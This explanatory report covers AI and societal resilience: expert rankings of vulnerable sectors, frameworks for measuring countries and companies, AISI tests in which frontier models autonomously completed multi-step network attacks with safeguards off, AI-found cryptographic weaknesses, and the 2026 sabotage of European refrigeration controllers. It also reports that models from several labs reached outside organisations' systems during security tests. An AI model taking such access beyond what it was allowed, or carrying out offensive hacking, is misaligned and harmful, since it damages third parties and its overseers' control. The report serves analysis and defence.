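Averaging over 24 risks favours sectors with many moderate problems over those with a few severe ones. With equal weights, a sector that scores 3 on every risk would rank above one that scores 5 on two risks and 2 on the other 22, which averages 2.25, even if the lower-ranked sector could suffer a disaster. Saeri and colleagues used a weighted average, which may reduce this effect but would not necessarily remove it.

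The experts qualified through their knowledge of AI risks and didn't have to know how a farm or a warehouse works. About 79% were from Europe or North America, so the ranking may fit those economies better than countries where most people make their living from farming.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Two of the paper's 188 authors work there. These ties are relevant because finance ranks near the top, but a bank wouldn't obviously want its own industry to look vulnerable, and two people could hardly have shifted the medians.

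The ratings cover exposure and sensitivity but not coping or adaptive capacity, which is perhaps their largest gap. A bank that could restore its records overnight would get the same score as one that needed a month.

### Measuring countries and companies

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues designed for countries, does include these capacities. Instead of experts' overall impressions, it uses indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for something harder to measure. For cyberattacks, a country's vulnerability might depend on how heavily it relies on digital services. Its coping capacity might depend on how quickly organisations install software fixes and how many security professionals are available. Its adaptive capacity might depend on how many more are in training. For chemical and biological attacks, the indicators include population density,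 stocks of medicines and long-term emergency planning. Some indicators, such as income per person and tax revenue as a share of the economy, apply to all of these attacks.

A trial on Australia showed how hard this is in practice. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed data, and much of the other information was out of date. They also had no standard for what counts as a resilient country, so they could not say whether Australia was doing well enough, and they gave it no overall score. They did identify specific weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the government's own security practices. These findings are probably more useful to a minister than a ranking or score, because a minister can act on them, for example by buying medicines.

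The framework covers only two kinds of risk so far. In 2026, Simons and colleagues extended it to AI agents and applied it to the companies that deploy them instead of to countries. Their version has 16 indicators: four for what a company adds to society's vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. The vulnerability indicators include how much an agent may do without a person's approval, the coping indicators include whether someone can halt it quickly, and the adaptive indicators include whether the company reports incidents publicly.

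They tried it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was best for safety measures the company can also sell, such as security products and controls on agents' identities. It was weaker for commitments that could cost money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by an agent, and limits the company promises in advance not to cross. The documents show only what Microsoft discloses, so its actual practices may be stronger or weaker than they suggest. Still, the pattern is consistent with companies building the kinds of resilience they can charge for.

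### Which sectors US federal documents cover

Governments could fill such gaps. Hung and colleagues examined whether the United States focuses on the sectors the Delphi panel considered most vulnerable. They used an AI model to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. For each risk, they compared each sector's vulnerability with the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector.

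Finance had the largest gap between vulnerability and coverage. The experts rated its vulnerability to fraud 5 out of 5, but only 20% of the documents that deal with fraud mention it. With the 1-to-5 ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its vulnerability is 1 and its coverage 0.2, a gap of 0.8. Finance appears in no more than 30% of the documents in any of the seven broad groups of risks. Public administration, which the experts mostly considered less vulnerable, appears in more than half of the documents in every group.

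Mentions can also be brief, so Hung and colleagues checked whether the documents set out specific measures. Of the 93 that mention finance, 36 do so in detail, compared with 282 of the 415 that mention national security. When they combined the number of mentions with the level of detail, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

This does not prove that banks and hospitals lack protection, because the collection leaves out most general laws, and both sectors have many rules that apply whether or not a decision involves AI. A minor proposal also counts as much as a major executive order. The gaps depend on the Delphi ratings too, so if the experts underrated a sector, it will appear to need less attention than it does.

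The documents are more useful for showing which risks governments have barely begun to consider. Only nine of the 684 mention dangers from AI agents interacting with one another, and only one discusses them in detail. New rules may also take a long time to pass. Hung and colleagues found several measures that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest took 664 days, but it concerned a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, so it is weak evidence of how fast Congress could act in an emergency.

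## Software and cryptography, where AI finds weaknesses

Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many take weeks or months to do so. In 2026, AI made flaws much easier for both attackers and defenders to find. It also helped researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which will take years to replace.

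### The life of a software flaw

Suppose 10,000 organisations use a file-sharing program with a programming mistake that nobody has noticed for nine years. The mistake lets a stranger download any file without a password. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it as an update. A public catalogue then lists the flaw under its own number, and each organisation has to install the update on its own computers.

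If attackers discover a software flaw before the maintainers do, they have a "zero-day", so called because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. If the maintainers find the flaw first and release an update, attackers can compare it with the old version to see what changed, then exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

The danger therefore lies in the time between the discovery of a weakness and the installation of the update that fixes it. Suppose that 10,000 organisations need the update, and that each week half of those still without it install it. If attackers need three weeks to turn the update into a working attack, 1,250 organisations are still unprotected when the attack is ready. If AI lets attackers do the same work in a day, about 9,060 are unprotected, roughly seven times as many, even though organisations install the update as quickly as before.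 To get back to 1,250, half of the remaining organisations would have to install it every eight hours.

AI can also help software maintainers by finding flaws before attackers do and drafting fixes, but installing those fixes is harder to speed up. A cloud company can update its own servers within hours, but a hospital may have to test an update on equipment that it can't easily switch off, and the makers of some old machines no longer issue updates. Organisations that run the same software also share its flaws, so an attacker who has built one attack can use it on every organisation that hasn't yet installed the fix.

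### From an easy test network to a hard one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to plan an attack, carry out its many steps and recover when something fails. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that range imitated a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers had planted a route for the model to find.

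Claude Mythos at first completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack. AISI explains the trend by saying that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can't easily make an AI model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

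AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase per year. Newer models have since exceeded its projections.

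Simulated networks might flatter the models, but a test on real software and hardware also showed large gains. The security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
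| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The zeros in the last row suggest that the best-protected systems could still keep these models out.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, was meant to be such a system. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Nobody planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results that AISI published on 1 December:

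| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run took the five hours cited in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve the same streak about one time in twenty. Even so, the result is far better than the 3 in 10 achieved on a much easier network seven months earlier.

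The conditions of the test favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and a good team would have many chances to notice an intrusion lasting fifteen hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Real attackers often get that far by deceiving one employee, so the error weakens the test as evidence but doesn't make it irrelevant.

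Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the simulated company had no cloud systems or real employees, which would have offered more ways in. AISI calls the results a floor for what the models can do. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the difference between that model and its successors may be smaller than the results suggest.

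The low cost may matter more than the perfect score. An attacker who paid $168 per attempt and succeeded only once in a hundred attempts would break even if that success brought in $16,800, and many small firms have that much to lose. However, the $168 covers only the use of the model. It doesn't include the expense of avoiding detection and collecting the money, or account for the risk of prison.

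Criminals also can't simply buy the model that AISI tested. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", a level a model reaches if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI therefore released the model with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

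That arrangement creates an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner describes, but perhaps a short one. Anyone can download open-weight models and strip their safeguards. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. If open-weight models trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by six months, attackers would have an unrestricted equivalent by the middle of 2027. AISI warns that the earlier gap does not predict whether open models will match the jumps of 2026, so the buffer could also last longer.

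AI systems have also caused incidents without any hostile user. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the systems of outside organisations during security tests, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models had not spread to criminals at the time, which supports Lawfare's objection that a capability can be dangerous while still inside the company that built it.

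### What happened outside the tests

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence, and soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, they told company boards that having security controls isn't enough, and that leaders need to be confident the controls will work during a real incident. In the terms used earlier, they were asking for coping capacity as well as protection.

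More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August. They said that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only a limited time to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories would gain from a rush to buy defences, because they sell security products or the AI models that attackers and defenders both use. The British agency, which has less commercial interest, reached much the same conclusion.

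The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Because the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, a constant share means attackers are using twice as many. In round numbers, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws in 2025 would be 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number used to stay the same. Defenders also have twice as much to do. A company whose software contains 1% of the recorded flaws now has 1,000 fixes to install instead of 500, and 14 of them close flaws that attackers use, up from 7. The company can't reliably tell in advance which 14.

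But many of these flaws had been in the code for years before they were recorded, and once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. The surge in recorded flaws could therefore leave society safer in the long run, if repairs keep up.

Some software makers are keeping up. The news site Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

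Repairs elsewhere appear much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had only been reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's November article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, far below the half that defenders had to exceed in the simplified offence-defence calculation. The true figure is probably higher, because some reports are recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire more people to handle hundreds of AI-generated reports.

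Defenders do best when the people who search for flaws can also repair them. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. Its engineers found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They did not need an outside maintainer to read a report or customers to install anything.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, believes attackers can use AI with fewer constraints than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if their AI agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong server.

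For most of the year, attacks did not rise as the warnings implied they would. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, experts had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in known flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. These statements could both be true if some criminals switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if victims' reports took time to arrive. VulnCheck's steady 1.4% doesn't show whether attacks rose, because it counts flaws rather than attacks, and criminals can use a single flaw against one organisation or ten thousand.

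These attacks have little in common with the original research in Zero Energy. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The attackers combined hacking software originally made to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This gave them greater speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. So far, the damage seems to result mainly from organisations neglecting basic security, and less from AI systems discovering unknown weaknesses.

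This is why the NCSC emphasises installing updates so strongly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Connecting fewer systems is probably more practical for a hospital with old equipment, because a machine that attackers can't reach is in less danger until it is fixed. Installing every update within hours also has risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, because so many customers received it at nearly the same time.

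Organisations that neglect security often don't bear the whole loss. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A clinic that puts off replacing its computers keeps the savings, but if criminals steal its records, the patients permanently lose their privacy. Patients also have no practical way to check how quickly a clinic installs updates.

### Why encryption is harder to repair

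Installing an update works only if a computer can tell a genuine update from a forged one. Computers do this with cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages and digital signatures. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A signature lets anyone check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Both usually rely on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse.

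RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on multiplication. Suppose a bank picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. A customer who wants to send the secret number 4 calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank uses its private exponent, 7, to calculate 31⁷, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the customer's number.

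The bank can also sign a message by using its private exponent first. To sign the number 4, it calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers, since 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

A thief would need the private exponent to read the customer's message or forge the bank's signature. The bank found it by calculating (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and choosing a number whose product with the public exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20 (3 × 7 = 21). The thief can do the same after factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which takes a moment. Real banks use products of about 617 digits, and no publicly known method can factor those on existing computers in a useful time.

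People trust encryption methods such as RSA because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. That is good evidence that they are secure, but not proof, and a new idea could quickly make them less secure. Unlike a software flaw, which affects only the programs that contain it, a mathematical weakness in RSA would affect every program that uses RSA, even those written correctly.

Payments, private messages, online identity and software updates all depend on cryptography, so a flaw in it could expose much of the economy. It could also compromise the systems people would use to repair the damage. If attackers could forge a software maker's signature, they could send out harmful programs that computers would accept as official fixes, and organisations that install updates within hours would be hit first.

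Governments had already begun replacing RSA and a related method, elliptic curve cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could break both. A quantum computer calculates using the physics of very small particles. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for them, but a timetable drawn largely from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) shows that the move is slow.

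| Who | What they plan or have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | Require post-quantum methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | Complete the transition | 2030, moved forward from 2035 |

Organisations first have to find everywhere they use the old methods, including in software and devices they bought. Both ends of a connection need to support the new method before either can stop using the old one. Some equipment has built-in cryptography that can't be updated, so the owner has to replace or isolate it. A water company might need years for work that a software company with a large engineering team could finish in months.

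Replacing encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American secrets, says that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If a clinic takes 4 years to change its encryption and its records must stay secret for 20 years after that, someone who learns to break the old encryption 23 years from now would still expose some patients' secrets in records copied before the change.

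### The weaknesses that AI found

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) showed that AI could contribute original attacks on cryptography. It describes two results that Anthropic researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. AES mixes data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. Neither result affected any system in use.

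In comments reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing could hardly be better. Society is already choosing new cryptographic methods, so it is useful to learn which ones are weak before everyone depends on them. HAWK, for example, was still a candidate when the attack appeared. Green added the condition that AI does not undermine all of the hard problems the candidates rely on.

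In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They gave no technical details, but Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

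On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, while American and British officials said there was no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled financial markets. The NSA's instruction was consistent with the officials' reassurance, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still be urgent to fix if the repair takes four years.

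Anthropic published separate research in the same week on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto linked the NSA's advice to that research, but the companies say the weaknesses they reported are unrelated to it. Anthropic found no practical way to break the new standards, though it said it was somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. Organisations are therefore leaving methods with known weaknesses for others that are probably much safer but have a shorter track record. This is a good reason to build systems whose cryptography is easy to change again.

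The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*). The NSA has pushed back on such reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

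There is a serious case for a pause, whatever the NSA asked for. A method of breaking widely used encryption would be extremely valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and each new method discovered could leak before organisations have replaced the encryption it breaks. The NSA's interests are also not identical to the public's, because it spies on foreign communications and might prefer that fewer people know of such methods.

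Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against slowing down. She favours careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, but says that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause in the United States would stop American researchers from finding weaknesses without stopping anyone else. Defenders might then keep using a broken method because nobody on their side had looked for its flaws.

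Goldwasser's argument depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Suppose that a hostile group has a 30% chance each year of finding a given weakness by itself. Over the four years to the end of 2030, its chance of success is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). An organisation that finishes its move in six months has about a 16% chance of being too late. A pause by American companies would not change either figure unless the group depended on stealing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately and within months of each other, which suggests that any laboratory with a sufficiently capable model could make such discoveries. The case for a pause would be stronger if rivals were decades behind, because leaks would then matter more.

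The companies restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not announce a pause. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures are close to what Goldwasser recommends, but the secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are. A hospital manager, for example, has to decide how much to spend in response to a warning that almost nobody outside government and a few companies can verify.

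OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to migrate their own systems, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Few organisations have as much money or as many engineers. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing cryptography, expects the move to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations with small budgets. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the federal deadline of 2030 supports his view. The organisations that move last will still be using the old methods when the most people know how to break them.

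## The sabotage of food refrigeration in Europe in 2026

In October and November 2026, attackers sabotaged the refrigeration of several hundred European food businesses. By mid-November, nobody had shown that they used AI. Freezers, water pumps and small power stations depend on industrial controllers, simple computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Some of these controllers are among the last computers to get updates, and an attacker who changes a setting in one can spoil food or start a fire.

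Frost builds up on a freezer's cooling coil, so its controller regularly stops the cooling and warms the coil to melt the frost. In a supermarket, a supervisory controller coordinates the individual cabinets, records their temperatures and raises alarms. Doriane (2026), in *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*, explains that technicians can also open the supervisory controller's web page remotely to adjust the settings, which saves them a trip. But an attacker who reaches the same page can order a defrost that lasts for hours. The attacker doesn't need to install malware, because the controller carries out the order as it would a technician's.

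### Two nights of attacks

On the night of 11 October, attackers changed the defrost settings at about 700 French supermarkets and other large food shops. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from the French government's cyber crisis centre, describes heavy stock losses and at least 15 fires. The attackers also hit several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories. According to DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), they reportedly extended a defrost at a supermarket in Gradignan to eight hours, which raised the temperature to about 50°C.

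The losses were serious for some shops but small for the country. AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that France's finance minister said 700 of 10,000 supermarkets were affected and saw no risk to the food supply. *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) reports that one supermarket owner thought the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros. A total of €30 million would average about €43,000 for each of the 700 shops.

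A second wave followed on the night of 1 November. It hit more than 100 establishments in at least 11 countries, including Ireland, Sweden, Portugal and Romania, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Attackers also tried to break into British meat-processing businesses.

That night, they tampered with cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. *Après les supermarchés, les pirates des frigos s’attaquent aux réserves de sang* (Pujol, 2026) reports that they changed the target temperature from −30°C to 110°C before an on-call technician stepped in. The blood service, EFS (2026), says that the attackers had got into the system of one of its refrigeration suppliers. Its own monitoring and alarms detected the change, and staff secured the bags of plasma or moved them to other cold rooms without losing any.

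### Why outsiders could reach the controllers

Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones were either old models that no longer received security updates or newer models with outdated software. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attackers also hit equipment from other brands. Copeland, like Danfoss, pointed to a discontinued generation of controllers. The shops had in common a control page that strangers could reach over the internet, more than a particular flaw.

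Such pages are easy to find. On 11 October, Censys, a search engine for internet-connected devices, showed 2,991 Danfoss control panels worldwide, 1,825 of them in France (Poireault, 2026, *France*). The French total is more than twice the number of sites the attackers hit there, so the damage could have been considerably worse.

Owners had 14 months to install the last of the fixes that Danfoss released in March and August 2025, but about 74% of the visible French panels still lacked at least one of them. At that pace, it would take about two and a quarter years from the last release for half of the panels to get them all.

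They had also received a more specific warning in August 2026, when the security firm Claroty reported that many Danfoss controllers were directly accessible from the internet. One of its researchers showed how to combine two of the flaws to switch off the cooling while the controller displayed false temperatures. Attackers then probed European refrigeration systems weeks before they struck, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026).

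It is less clear how the attackers got in. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* attributes the attacks on Danfoss equipment to unpatched controllers, whereas DomainTools blames default passwords and settings. Both could be right, since the attackers may have used different methods at different shops. The difference matters for repairs because an update removes a software flaw but doesn't change a default password. Taking the page off the internet protects against both.

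### Who carried out the attacks

On 9 November, CERT-FR blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The best evidence is probably that the attackers used the same infrastructure to scout Schneider Electric controllers, with techniques the unit has used since at least April. The unit had also claimed responsibility for a campaign that hit Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April.

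Other evidence in the report is weaker. Investigators found traces of Farsi, but someone else could have planted them. The attackers searched for targets with FOFA, which the unit often uses but anyone can use. A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, when it was already in the news. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased".

Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, reportedly claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November. DomainTools notes that the details in the video were already public and that no independent forensic evidence supports the claim. It adds that nobody outside the French government has verified the case against Iran. Romania's national cybersecurity director considered the attacks unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. But the use of an easy method is weak evidence that no state was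 involved, because state hackers have no reason to choose a harder one.

*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) points out that the French report does not explain the second wave. Sekoia found that the attackers used the same method in both waves. But by November the first attack had been in the news for three weeks, so a different group may have copied it.

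CERT-FR links the October attack to simultaneous attacks, with moderate effects, on controllers at several small French hydroelectric plants. American agencies say that Shahid Kaveh is another name for CyberAv3ngers, a group they connect to attacks on US water utilities in 2023. Hackers attacked American water treatment plants again in July 2026, and Minnesota and Michigan reported attacks on water systems that summer. Satter and Stargardter list the July attacks among the alleged digital incidents of the Iran war, which began in February, but that doesn't establish who carried them out.

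Society is probably more sensitive to an attack on a water plant than to one on a supermarket, even if the controllers are equally easy to reach. Shoppers can usually go to another supermarket, but most households have only one water supplier.

### What AI could add

Two days after the first attack, it was unclear whether AI had played any part. One computer scientist said an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused it. The evidence published since points to deliberate sabotage and doesn't establish that AI was involved. DomainTools calls the method "trivial" and thinks anyone who found the controllers could have used it.

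The businesses became exposed when someone connected their controllers to the internet, and many remained exposed because nobody installed the updates. The attacks therefore don't show that more capable AI made these businesses more vulnerable, but they do show how much an attacker with AI could find to exploit in businesses that use little AI themselves. The experts' low scores for food and similar sectors may understate this risk.

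AI might not have added much to this attack. If anyone who finds a controller can already misuse it, most people don't need more skill to attack one. They may have no reason to, and the French attackers apparently didn't ask for a ransom. AI probably makes more difference to slightly harder attacks, such as combining two flaws, as Claroty did, or working out what the settings on an unfamiliar pump do.

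RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports this expectation. It finds that a coding agent can now write and run attack scripts on demand, although some people without technical skills may still struggle to install it. In RAND's tests, one AI model also saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. If that happens outside tests, a controller that has been only partly repaired could be cheaper to attack the second time.

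At least one attacker has reportedly used AI against industrial equipment. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes a report from the industrial security firm Dragos about a campaign against nine Mexican government targets and a water utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker used commercial AI models, which autonomously targeted the utility's control systems. This is stronger evidence that attackers are trying to use AI to take over control systems than that they can do so.

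AISI has measured the skill more directly. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on The Last Ones, AISI's small office network, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the tests showed no sign of this levelling off. An attacker may therefore be able to get better results from the same model by paying for more computing power.

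The industrial test, Cooling Tower, has fewer steps, but at first no model completed it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview both failed on the ordinary computer systems they had to get through before reaching the control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also small and undefended, and AISI gave the models initial access.

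Supermarkets may learn as much from the earlier failures as from the successes. In Cooling Tower, a model had to get through other computers before it could reach the industrial equipment. Many of the French controllers had no such barrier, because anyone could open their control pages directly. Where the barrier does exist, it may protect less than it used to, because newer models have beaten AISI's hardest office network.

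Attackers may soon have similar models without safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to Cooling Tower, open-weight models would match AISI's May 2026 result by about the end of the year. Infrastructure operators can also test AI models with Stormbreaker, a platform described by the US Department of Energy. It lets them make an attack or defence task progressively harder until a model fails.

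### Quick disconnection, slow repair

French owners reacted quickly after the attack. Within three days, the number of Danfoss panels that Censys could see in France fell from 1,825 to 537, a drop of 71%. But Poireault reports that the owners were disconnecting the controllers, not updating them. Panels with and without the fixes disappeared at about the same rate, whereas the share with the fixes would have grown if owners had installed updates.

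Disconnecting a controller reduces its exposure immediately, even if the maker will never update it again. It doesn't remove the flaws, so the danger returns if a technician reconnects the controller for convenience. Technicians may also have to visit the shop for adjustments they used to make remotely.

Owners outside France were slower to act. The number of visible panels there fell by only about a sixth in the same three days, from 1,166 to 966. Some owners may have disconnected their panels later in October, so these figures don't prove that inaction made the second wave possible. Still, the second wave came three weeks after the sabotage in France had shown the risk.

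Fully repairing a refrigeration system takes much longer than disconnecting it. Shops face the same obstacles as hospitals with old machines, because they can't easily switch off their freezers to test an update, and a discontinued controller may never get one. Refrigeration equipment also often stays in use much longer than an office laptop, which its owner will probably replace within a few years.

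Cleaning up after an attack also requires work on each system. IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026) summarises the government's instructions for controllers that attackers may have reached. Owners had to restore the factory settings, install any available fixes, change the passwords, check the accounts and reconfigure the equipment from scratch. If this takes one technician a day per shop, a chain with 80 affected shops and four technicians needs 20 working days.

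The chain Coopérative U had 80 affected shops out of 2,000, but most of them kept their refrigeration working. A large chain can absorb the loss of some stock more easily than a butcher with a single cold room. Either way, much of the loss falls on the business that owns the equipment, so it has a stronger reason to act than a clinic whose patients would suffer most from a theft of records. This may help explain why so many French panels disappeared from the internet within three days.

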